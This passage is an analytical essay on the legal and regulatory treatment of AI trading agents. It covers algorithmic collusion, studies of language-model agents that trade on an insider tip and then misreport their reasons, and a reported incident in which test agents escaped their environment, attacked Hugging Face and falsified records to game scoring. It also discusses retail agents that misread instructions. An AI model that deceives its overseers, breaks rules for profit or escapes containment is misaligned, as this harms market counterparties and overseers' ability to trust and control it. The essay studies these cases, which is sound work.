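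*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies the question in a simulated financial market. A few informed traders see a private signal of an asset's value before choosing how much to trade. "Noise traders" buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value. A third group of investors ignores the latest information and buys when the price is low compared with the asset's usual value. A market maker sets the price, trying to keep it accurate without holding too much of the asset. Each round involves a new asset, so nobody can profit by waiting.

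The informed traders here collude by trading less. In a much simpler market, for example, a share trades at $10, two traders know it is worth $12, and every 100 shares they buy between them push the price up by $1. If they compete, each buys about 67 shares, the price rises to about $11.33, and each makes about $44. If they collude and buy 50 each, the price rises to $11 and each makes $50. The people selling to them then lose $100 in total, compared with about $89 when the two traders compete.

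Each trader is tempted to cheat. If one buys 75 shares while the other buys 50, the cheat makes about $56, which is about $6 more than by holding back, and the other's profit drops to $37.50. But if the other trader then competes for the next two rounds, the cheat gives up about $11 in profit. Holding back is therefore worthwhile as long as each trader can tell when the other has cheated and will respond.

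Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that used Q-learning, a basic kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of a situation and an action. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, and the action is the number of shares to trade. After each round, the program updates one estimate:

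new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The number α sets how much weight the program gives to the latest result, and ρ sets how much it gives to future profit. The program is not told that it has rivals. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to test it, and does so less often as training goes on.

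When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the programs learn something close to the arrangement above. At first they trade heavily, because this is profitable against rivals acting at random. Once all of them do it, their profits fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that light trading is more profitable after a round with only a moderate price move. They start to trade lightly after such rounds, which makes moderate moves more common. After a large price move, they still estimate that heavy trading is more profitable, so they return to it for a while. A program that trades too heavily therefore triggers a spell of heavy trading by the others, which reduces its own profits. This works as a punishment, although none of the programs has a concept of punishment.

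In a noisier market, the programs can't connect prices with one another's trades well enough for this to work. Many end up colluding anyway, through a shared error that the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose heavy trading is really worth $60 a round and light trading $50. If bad luck pushes a program's estimate for heavy trading down to $45, the program switches to light trading and stops experimenting, so the estimate is never corrected. If good luck pushes the estimate up to $80 instead, the program keeps trading heavily and the estimate comes back down. Only underestimates last, and luck affects heavy trades more because more money depends on them. When every program makes this error, they all trade lightly and earn more than they would by competing.

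According to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, both routes make the market harder to trade in, make prices less informative about what assets are worth, and move them further from true values. With little noise, the extra profit comes mainly from investors who bet that price moves will reverse, including some small investors, but with a lot of noise it comes from the noise traders.

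Q-learning is much simpler than what a serious trading firm would use, and real markets have rivals who come and go, so the experiments are better evidence of how collusion can arise than of how much exists. Language models may need much less practice to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing sellers, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how high prices went. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues tested language-model sellers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers, as on a stock exchange. The sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages, though investigators could at least read such messages.

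### Looking for an agreement that isn't there

Competition law mainly punishes agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers collusion in financial markets, but prosecutors usually look for communication or other evidence of a shared plan. Two petrol stations don't break the law just by watching each other's signs and keeping their prices high. The programs in these experiments leave even less evidence, since their owners may never have heard of one another.

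Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion because collusion means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there wasn't one. He also asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, but the people on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever we call it. A better reason to hesitate is that it is ordinary for a large trader to buy slowly to avoid pushing up the price, and no court would want to order a fund to buy more shares than it wishes to.

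The law could instead require deployers to monitor how their programs respond to rivals. A firm might simulate a rival that trades heavily for one round, then check whether its own program retaliates and later returns to normal trading. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed making it illegal to use pricing programs that reward and punish competitors in this way, whether or not the firms have an agreement. This approach would suit the first kind of learned collusion well. A firm that found retaliation and kept the program running would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the behavior.

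Such a test would miss artificial stupidity, because those programs don't retaliate. But a firm that tested its program properly would discover that it was passing up profit and would probably want to retrain it, so firms may fix some of these cases without a regulator. Where programs do retaliate, firms have a reason to keep them as they are, because a program that holds back earns its owner more.

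### Agents that herd

Programs can also do damage by making the same trade at the same time. The danger is greatest when they share a model, data or instructions, as when Barton's crypto fleet rushed into one token. Svetlova (2022), in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, reports a claim by the MIT professor Andrew Lo that synchronised losses among AI models caused the crash of March 2020. The effect of any such losses is hard to separate from that of the pandemic, which also gave human investors strong reason to sell.

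Regulators have become more worried about this as more firms rely on a few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned in 2024 that widespread use of common models and data could make markets move together. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that similar models might lead firms to take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also said a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause them.

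A single firm can't easily fulfil a duty to avoid correlated models, because it doesn't know what its competitors are running and may owe its clients the best model it can get, which is probably the one everybody else wants. A regulator could ask firms and suppliers which models are in use and act when too much trading depends on one of them, perhaps by requiring some of those firms to hold more capital or cut their positions. A platform running thousands of agents could do more by itself, for example by showing them different lists of assets or spreading their orders over the day.

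Variety among suppliers would only partly help. Goldstein told Wharton that similar algorithms make collusion easier but aren't necessary for it, and that programs can become alike by learning from one another. Off switches can also lead firms to herd. Svetlova cites an earlier Financial Stability Board warning that firms might all switch off their programs when in doubt, then hesitate to switch them on again until others had done so.

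### Sharing responsibility

Svetlova points out that a risk to the whole system can build up even when nobody misuses a program and no program malfunctions, and that the people who suffer may have had nothing to do with the market. A farmer in Spain who has never owned a share might lose income because of a crash in New York. Philosophers' conclusions range from "no one is at fault" to "everyone is responsible". One of them, Luciano Floridi, uses the term "faultless responsibility" for cases where many neutral actions combine to produce something bad.

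Shared responsibility makes more sense as a reason for all the trading firms to contribute than as a judgment of blame. A programmer whose agent sold ten contracts on 6 May 2010 has done nothing to feel guilty about, but the firms all profit from a market that their programs together make more fragile. They could pay into a common fund for victims, as people have proposed for other harms by machines.

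It is hard to decide how much each firm should pay into a fund. Charging by the number of trades would penalise firms that stayed and kept buying, while those that switched off at 2:44 would pay less. Kirilenko and colleagues also expect fast traders to pass taxes and fees on to other investors, with the least sophisticated paying the most. It would be better to charge for practices that add to the danger, such as selling without a price limit, but someone would need to identify those practices before the next crash.

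Reed and colleagues suggest dividing accountability according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Their proposal is about suppliers of AI systems, but it also works for a market. On 6 May the fund could see the price falling, and each high-frequency trader could see its own holdings. The exchange could see nearly all the buy orders disappearing from its book, and it could stop trading. That is a good reason to give exchanges the main duty to prevent such collapses, even though no exchange sold anything.

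### What an exchange can do

The simplest safeguard is a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a sharp price move. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee wanted to keep the temporary circuit breakers introduced after the crash but turn them into moving price limits. US exchanges now use such limits. A large company's shares normally can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. This rule would have prevented Accenture's shares from trading at a cent, regardless of what any program did. The SEC also banned market makers' placeholder quotes in late 2010.

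After a pause, an exchange usually reopens trading in a share with an auction, in which it collects orders for a while and then fills as many as it can at a single price. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by auctions because slower traders have time to return and nobody gains by racing to sell first. Some economists would go further and replace continuous trading with very frequent auctions, perhaps ten a second. This would remove much of the reward for speed, but it wouldn't create buyers if every program were still selling.

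The evidence that pauses work is good, though slightly weaker than it looks. The E-mini recovered almost immediately after its five-second halt, but Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. During the crash, reported prices for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, at nearly the same time as the halt, the system began to label these prices as late, and the recovery started straight afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were old. The researchers call this preliminary, and both explanations could be partly true.

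Pauses can also cause trouble. On the morning of 24 August 2015, the new limits triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Some of the shares and funds were halted at different times, so traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth, which made them less willing to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues had admitted that coordinating pauses across competing exchanges would be difficult.

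None of this would stop learned collusion, which makes prices move less than they should and so never trips a circuit breaker. Hiding information so that programs couldn't use prices to monitor one another might not help either. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, less informative prices only led programs to collude through artificial stupidity instead of learned punishment. Wharton suggests slower, less dramatic measures, such as reducing the concentration of AI technology and data in a few firms. A regulator that sees every firm's orders could also look for groups of programs that trade lightly together and then all trade aggressively after a large price move, a pattern that no single firm can see from its own records.

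## Language-model agents that break rules on their own initiative

Unlike the programs that learned to collude, which had no information about competition law, an agent built on a large language model can explain that insider trading (trading on important confidential information) is illegal and then do it anyway. In a 2023 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 did this and hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

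### A merger tip and pressure to perform

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, put GPT-4 in charge of trading at an invented firm, where it was under pressure to improve its results. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. The firm's management disapproved of insider trading, and nobody told GPT-4 to lie. In many runs it bought the shares and, when reporting to its manager, gave some other reason for the purchase.

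The researchers also varied Alpha's instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging the trade, while keeping the opportunity and the pressure the same. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that this substantially changed how often Alpha used the tip.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models, all free to download, in the same position. It combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs with a single agent. It also ran the same tests with teams of three agents.

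| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Misreported the reason (of those that traded) | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept to the story when asked directly (of those that misreported) | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three (of all runs) | 31.0% | 62.2% |

In a team of agents, one gathered information, another recommended a trade, and the last made the decision and reported it. Human firms often divide work this way so that people can check one another, but here it nearly doubled the rate of insider trading. Ethical instructions generally helped, but agents under the most severe pressure still often used the tip, so a deployer can't rely on such instructions to prevent insider trading.

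These percentages don't predict how Robinhood's agents will behave, because the seven models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, an automated judge classified the results, and every test was set in the same invented firm. *DecepEval* (2026) is a broader benchmark, with more than 1,500 cases, that compares how pressure, incentives, opportunity and conflict each affect deception.

### Whether the agent meant it

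When Amy asked one version of Meta's Llama whether it had known about the merger, the model wrote in its private reasoning that it needed "to formulate a deceptive response". It then told Amy that its algorithms had identified the company's potential. If a human trader had written down the same plan to deceive, a prosecutor would need little other evidence.

Shkolnikov thinks this sort of evidence is weaker than it looks. A program that tossed one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without any intent to deceive. Language models also generate their words partly at random, so a model can produce a false answer even when it gave the true one a higher probability.

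To look for something more than chance, Shkolnikov varied whether Amy already knew about the tip. The test used two more recent models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured, before each model answered, how strongly it favoured hiding the tip. Both models leaned more towards hiding it if she hadn't already heard, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13. The differences were 59 and 25 points when the questions were worded positively, but only 8 and 1 when they were worded negatively.

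The models' answers depended at least somewhat on whether there was anyone to mislead, which is a good part of what we mean by deceit. But Shkolnikov argues that this doesn't show the aim to mislead was the model's own, because it could have come from the prompt or the training data. Telling the models to hide the source of the trade increased concealment far more than giving them a motive to hide it.

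Whether an agent's aim is its own matters less for accountability than for the philosophy of mind. If the prompt supplied the aim, an investigation can start with the person who wrote it. But "maximise quarterly returns" is an ordinary instruction to give a trader, and someone who writes it hasn't asked for a crime.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Suppose a bank accidentally emails a trading firm about a secret merger. The firm's agent reads the email and buys 50,000 shares at $20. When the merger becomes public, the price rises to $26, and the firm gains $300,000 that the sellers would otherwise have had. The firm had told its agent to obey the law, and no person at the firm saw the email before the trade. Insider trading liability in the United States generally requires scienter, or a guilty state of mind, and it is hard to say who had one.

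The law could treat the agent's apparent state of mind as the firm's. A US company can already be guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had forbidden it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts routinely infer intent, or attribute it to someone else, because they need a way to allocate blame, and that intent in law has never been a simple report of what was in somebody's head. On this view, the law can give weight to an agent's apparent intent without treating the agent as a person, and humans remain responsible.

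This approach needs good evidence of what the agent was trying to do. The agent's written reasoning may not be what drove the trade, as Barton's crypto agents showed when they cited deleted instructions. A court could rely on the agent's conduct instead. If the agent had never bought shares in the company before and bought 50,000 of them a minute after reading the email, the court could fairly easily infer that it traded on the email.

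It also needs an obvious employer. A trading firm fits that role, but a retail customer doesn't. It would be absurd to convict a customer of insider trading because an agent they rented through an app found a confidential document.

The result can be harsh even for a firm. When an employee breaks the law on their own initiative, prosecutors can punish the employee and treat the firm more leniently, but when an agent does so, they can punish only the firm. A broker running thousands of agents would probably commit several frauds if they all received an insider tip, however hard it had tried to prevent fraud.

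### Treating the agent as a defective tool

A different approach is to ignore the agent's apparent intentions and ask whether the product was faulty. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, compares AI agents with self-driving cars. As cars become more autonomous, the law increasingly moves responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers. The reasoning is that a passenger with no control over the driving shouldn't be held responsible for it, which also fits the retail customer well.

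A claim of this kind needs a standard for what a sound product would do, and Onyame and colleagues offer evidence for one. They trained their models on general examples of honesty, none about trading, and then used a small honest model to correct each larger one. The share of single-agent runs that ended in sustained deception fell from 31 to 6 percent. Scores on standard tests fell by about three percentage points at most. If a supplier could have made its model much more honest with so little loss of ability, and didn't, it is easier to call the product defective.

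But the deployer affects the product's behaviour too, whereas car passengers usually can't tell the car to drive recklessly. When the agents were told to be ruthless, 60 percent of the single-agent runs ended in sustained deception before the extra training, and 11 percent did after it. A supplier could fairly reply that nothing is wrong with a tool that becomes ruthless when its user asks it to.

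The bigger problem is that the firm in the example lost nothing, since its supposedly defective tool made it $300,000. The losses fell on strangers who sold their shares too early, and product liability law mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses.

Calling the agent a tool also makes it easy to overlook its lying. Unlike a broken calculator, it can invent a respectable explanation for what it did, so a firm learns very little by checking the agent against its own reports. The firm would do better to keep a separate record of what the agent has read and compare it with what the agent buys.

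### Judging the decision to deploy

A court may find it simpler to ignore the agent's state of mind and judge only the people who deployed it. It would ask what they knew about such agents and what they did about it. Professionals have had access to published warnings since 2023 that a language model under pressure may trade on an inside tip and conceal that it did so. A careful firm would limit which emails its agent can read and block its trades in any company about which the firm holds confidential information.

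A firm might do all this and still have an agent that gets hold of a tip. Nobody would then be at fault, but the firm would still have the $300,000. The approach also depends on evidence of what people at the firm knew, and the firm usually holds that evidence.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A similar incident happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, though it didn't involve trading. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

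METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were accidentally impossible. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

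The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it regarded this as manipulation. METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human but none that alerted one.

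METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the details are less certain than the overall findings.

The incident makes it look harder to treat agents as employees. The agents often appeared to know they were doing wrong, but they had also tried to falsify their own records because they believed the scorer would read them. They succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated. A court that wanted to establish an agent's intent from its records would first have to check that the records were accurate, and would also have to decide which of 700 agents' reasons counted.

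Shkolnikov emphasizes what humans contributed to the incident. The task prompt gave the agents their objective, and OpenAI's software kept running them and feeding the results back to them. On this reading, the incident is strong evidence of dangerous abilities and weak control, but it doesn't show that the models had malicious aims of their own.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of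 agents more than 80 times during testing.

California's case against OpenAI is about a human decision, because its allegations concern what the company knew, what it left out and what it told the public. The state therefore doesn't need to determine any agent's intent. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

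OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The point about being singled out may be fair, but it makes foreseeability harder to deny, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could presumably foresee it too. It also doesn't help much that other labs run the same risks, since following common practice didn't protect the tug owners without radios from liability.

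The dispute also shows that such cases depend heavily on the defendant's records. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a nonprofit sued OpenAI in September on the blunter theory that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says that suit has no merit. If a court accepted the theory in full, it could hold a company responsible even if the company had been careful.

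Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That conclusion would be hindsight if the accident were the only evidence, but much less so if the company had already lost control of its agents many times.

### Securities law without a person who decided

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, thinks agents like these threaten the foundations of US securities law. In *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), a series of five articles, he argues that the law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". When an agent makes its own plans over a long period, without human direction at each step, there may be no person who made the decision. This is especially a problem for market manipulation law, which Hall says has always assumed an actor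 who intends to mislead the market.

Hall is right about fraud, insider trading and manipulation, but the argument is weaker for the rest of securities law. The SEC penalised Knight Capital without finding that anyone had decided to send four million bad trades, because the Market Access Rule requires brokers to maintain adequate risk controls.

In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks whether there is a substitute for scienter (a guilty mind) when no person is behind a financial crime. One candidate is the agent's own apparent intent, attributed to the firm as Gervais and Nay suggest. Another is recklessness by the people who deployed the agent, which still requires scienter but at an earlier point, when they chose to release it. A third is negligence, the standard that Senator Warner's lapsed bill would in effect have introduced.

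None of these fits criminal law well. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) expect prosecutors to struggle to find anyone criminally culpable and to turn to civil statutes instead. That seems reasonable when nobody knew what the agent was doing.

Hall wants Congress to act promptly rather than leave regulators to work out the rules through trial-and-error enforcement, as they did with cryptocurrency. Legislation would at least tell firms in advance what they must do, whereas under trial and error they would find out only when regulators acted against the first firm whose agent misbehaved in a new way.

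Congress could also impose liability regardless of fault. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for deployers as an open legal question, but warn that it would discourage people from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. This concern is stronger for compensation than for repayment. Handing back the $300,000 would leave a firm roughly where it would have been if its agent had ignored the email, but compensating everybody who lost money in a crash its agent helped to cause could bankrupt it. A defence of reasonable care therefore makes more sense for compensation.

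## Retail investors' AI agents: Robinhood in 2026

Since 27 May 2026, Robinhood customers have been able to deploy trading agents. Trading firms that deploy agents usually have programmers, a compliance department and enough money to absorb a day of heavy losses, but a Robinhood customer may have none of these.

### Connecting an agent

At first, customers had to bring an agent from another company. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives instructions for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and several others. The customer connects the AI app to Robinhood by adding a link in the app's settings. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. The customer then opens a separate account for the agent and puts money in it.

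The agent can trade only in this account, so the deposit is the main limit on what it can lose. It can read much more, including the balances, account numbers and order history of the customer's other Robinhood accounts. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, agents could initially only buy stocks and sell the ones they held. Finder reports that Robinhood later added options and crypto. Some options strategies can lose more than the customer put in, so the deposit is a weaker limit for an agent that can use them.

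In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) also promised a notification for every trade, a live record of the agent's activity and a button to disconnect it. Customers could choose to approve every purchase an agent made with a Robinhood credit card. For trades, Robinhood promised only that agents would show customers a preview "when appropriate", not that customers could require their approval.

By late October the product had changed a good deal. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises agents inside Robinhood's own app that take a few taps to set up and need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns approvals off. It also promises a "coming soon" feature that will let an agent research and trade continuously.

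The typical customer may also be changing. At the launch, Robinhood vice president Abhishek Fatehpuria said the company wanted to learn from early adopters who would bring their own tools, according to Fortune (2026). Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, The Information reports, or about one for every 400 customers. Many were experimenting, and some had agents compete to see which did best. These customers probably have a fair idea of how an agent can go wrong, but someone who sets one up in a few taps may not.

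### What Robinhood disclaims

Robinhood warns customers that agents can make errors, misinterpret instructions, act on outdated information and "behave in unexpected ways". It says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and that customers assume all the risk of the orders their agents place.

In the same launch statement, Robinhood told customers that if a trade looked wrong, its support team could review exactly what the customer had asked the agent to do and what the agent did. The company can evidently investigate an agent's conduct afterwards, even though it doesn't commit to watching for problems.

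Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* is more detailed. It applied to employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, so customers' terms may differ. Testers accepted that the agent might make trades they "did not individually anticipate" and that these trades would be final. They could pause the agent, but this wouldn't cancel orders Robinhood had already received. They also took full responsibility for any manipulative trading by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it".

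That last term may decide who pays in a dispute between Robinhood and a tester, but it can't establish the intent that a US prosecutor has to prove. If an agent starts spoofing without the tester's knowledge, having signed a form doesn't make the tester guilty of spoofing.

### A misread instruction

Suppose Priya, a nurse, moves $40,000 of savings into an agent account. She takes one of Robinhood's sample instructions, to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2 percent or more in a day, and applies it to a small drug company. She turns approvals off because she doesn't want interruptions at work. She expects the agent to buy once on each day the price falls that much.

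The agent checks the price once a minute, an interval Robinhood's testers could also set for their agents. It takes the instruction to mean that it should buy every time it finds the price down 2 percent. On Tuesday the stock opens 3 percent down and stays there. US exchanges are open for 390 minutes, so the agent makes 390 purchases and spends $39,000. That evening the company announces that its main drug has failed a trial. The shares open 80 percent lower on Wednesday, and Priya has lost $31,200 instead of the $80 she would have lost if the agent had bought only once, as she meant it to.

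Each order was small, at a fair price and for a stock she had chosen, so a limit on the price or size of an order would not have stopped any of them. A cap on daily spending would have worked, and so would a check for the same order arriving every minute.

Priya knew what she meant and how much she could afford to lose. She probably didn't know how often the agent checked the price, or that this mattered. She had some control, because her phone received a notification for every purchase. If she had looked during a break at 12:30, she would have found 180 of them, and she could have disconnected the agent and sold the shares for about what she had paid. She was careless not to look all day, though much of the appeal of an agent is that its owner doesn't have to watch it.

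Robinhood could see 390 identical orders putting nearly all of an account into one small company's shares. It also handles orders from thousands of agents, so it can learn much more easily than any customer how often they misread instructions. It chose the tools, the default settings and the limits. Market makers pay Robinhood for sending them orders, so it can gain from an agent's trading whether or not the customer does.

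The model's supplier knew more about the model than anyone else in the chain, though it knew the least about Priya. It could have tested how the model handles ambiguous instructions and trained it to ask whether she meant once a day or once a minute. That is probably the cheapest precaution anyone in the chain could have taken, but the supplier collects a subscription or usage fee whether or not it takes that precaution.

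If Priya used the in-app agent, Robinhood bears more of the responsibility. Its agreement with testers describes the agent as a language model combined with tools, skills and memory. Anthropic supplied the model for the test, and Robinhood runs everything else. In Barton's crypto fleets, the software around the model shaped the agents' behaviour more than their owners' instructions did, so Robinhood has a large share of the control even though it disclaims the results. The feature that wakes the agent every minute would also be Robinhood's, and a sensible designer might have it prompt the customer to limit how many times a day the agent may buy.

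All three bear some moral responsibility. Priya should have checked her phone, but Robinhood and the supplier could each have prevented the loss at little cost and protected every other customer at the same time.

### What Priya could recover

Priya's legal position is worse than this suggests. Under Robinhood's published disclosures, the company isn't responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. AI companies' consumer terms commonly disclaim the accuracy of the output and cap the company's liability, often at around the fees the customer has paid. If she uses the in-app agent, she may have no contract with the AI supplier. She could sue for negligence instead, but courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. In California, AB 316 would rule out only the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

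Regulation also requires brokers to supervise their own business and look for the best reasonably available price for customers' orders. The firm that sends the orders to an exchange, whether the broker or another firm it passes them to, must have the checks that Knight Capital lacked, including some protection against duplicate orders. None of this clearly helps Priya. The agent bought at fair prices, and its orders weren't obvious duplicates, because buying a little of the same stock repeatedly is a normal way to invest.

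Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required US brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. Nobody recommended the drug company to Priya, so the rule wouldn't apply to her purchases.

It might apply if she had used another sample instruction from Robinhood's overview, which suggests asking an agent to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. The agent would then choose the shares. If a human broker chose them for her, regulators could easily call it a recommendation. Robinhood says in the testers' agreement that the output comes from another company's model and doesn't represent Robinhood's recommendations. That is fairly convincing for an agent the customer brought from elsewhere, but less so for one that the customer finds in Robinhood's app and that uses Robinhood's tools and data.

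With an outside agent, the supplier looks more like the adviser. US law generally treats someone as an investment adviser if they are paid to advise others about securities as a business, and advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty and care. A supplier would reply that it sells a general-purpose model. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a similar argument in 2024, when the agency penalised a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that Ferguson thought the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. By October 2026, Zweifel-Keegan was writing that consumer protection liability extends to the actions of a company's autonomous agents. The supplier's argument is also weaker if it helps to promote its model for trading.

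A dispute between Priya and Robinhood would probably go to arbitration, as the testers' agreement requires. Arbitrators in the US securities industry have more freedom than judges to decide cases based on what seems fair, and one might well split the loss. But arbitrators seldom publish their reasons, so other customers would learn little from the result.

### Does a warning shift responsibility to the user?

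Robinhood can reasonably argue that Priya is responsible for her losses. She is an adult, she decided how much to deposit, and Robinhood told her that she could lose all of it. People can take risks with their own money, and someone who gives an agent $200 to see what happens has little to complain about if the agent loses it.

The argument depends on what the warning lets someone do. If Robinhood had told Priya that her agent would check every minute and might buy each time, she could have rewritten the instruction. With a warning that agents may behave in unexpected ways, she can do little except deposit less or not use the agent. That warning gives her a reason to limit the damage, so she bears some responsibility for putting in $40,000, but Robinhood and the supplier are still the ones who can prevent the mistake.

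A broad warning also makes it harder for the company that wrote it to claim that a problem could not have been predicted. Robinhood lists misinterpreted instructions among the risks, so it could hardly tell an arbitrator that such an error was unforeseeable.

Section 29(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act or the rules made under it. Priya can accept the risk that her agent will trade badly, but she can't excuse Robinhood from supervising its business or from seeking good prices. Her agreement also doesn't bind people who never signed it, including traders who lose money because her agent helped create a false price.

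Automation also weakens later warnings. One of the tools listed in Robinhood's instructions simulates an order and returns any warnings to the agent, which may not pass them on to the investor. Under the testers' agreement, people who turned on automated trading accepted that they might not see quotes and disclosures before a trade, even ones the law requires a broker to display.

Approvals are more useful than warnings because they arrive when the customer can still stop the trade. Priya would almost certainly have noticed when the agent asked to repeat the purchase a minute later. So Robinhood deserves credit for turning approvals on by default. But customers can click through approvals without reading them, as Citigroup's trader did with two pop-ups, and they can't approve anything while they are asleep. Robinhood advertises its planned continuous agents as a "team that never sleeps",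 but customers who want agents to trade while they sleep will have to turn off approvals, the best safeguard.

Banks face a similar problem with payments. US law limits what consumers must pay when someone makes an unauthorised transaction with their card or account. The bank trade association CBA points out that the limit may not apply if a consumer gives someone the card and that person makes purchases the consumer didn't intend. Consumers may therefore have to pay for their agents' mistakes. It is harsh to treat an agent's misunderstanding as the consumer's own decision just because the consumer once gave the agent access.

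### When the seller promised too much

An investor who can't hold anyone responsible for an AI system's trades may still be able to sue over what someone said about the system. The investor took this approach in *Tyndaris v VWM*, a London case that began after an AI-run investment lost money in early 2018.

Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, had let a system called K1 manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was his own money and the rest was borrowed. K1 estimated investors' mood from news and social media, predicted the movements of US stock futures and sent instructions to a broker. An Austrian company built it, but Li dealt with Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris, an investment firm, who showed him simulations with double-digit returns. K1 lost money regularly, including more than $20 million on 14 February 2018.

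Tyndaris sued VWM, Li's company, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM claimed about $23 million, alleging that Costa had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and said nobody had guaranteed a profit. No published judgment decides who was right, so the case isn't a precedent for either side.

VWM's theory is still useful because it avoids most of the difficulties that unforeseen trades create. A court would compare what Costa said about K1 and its testing with the truth, then ask whether Li had relied on those statements. It wouldn't have to ask whether anyone could have foreseen the trades of 14 February, because the truth of a claim about how well a program was tested doesn't depend on what the program does later.

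The theory would be harder to use against Robinhood, which tells customers that agents may perform poorly and may not suit them. But its advertising is more optimistic. At launch, it told customers they could build agents to manage their investments "safely and autonomously", and it later offered them "institutional power". An arbitrator might treat these phrases as ordinary sales talk. The company would face much greater legal risk if it made a specific false claim, such as that it had tested the agents on ambiguous instructions.

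### When the agent gives money away

In February 2026, a crypto bot called Lobstar Wilde reportedly sent a stranger on social media tokens worth about $250,000 instead of the intended small tip. Responsibility was simpler to assign than in Priya's case because the person who built the bot had also funded it, so there was no separate customer to compensate and no broker with a disclaimer.

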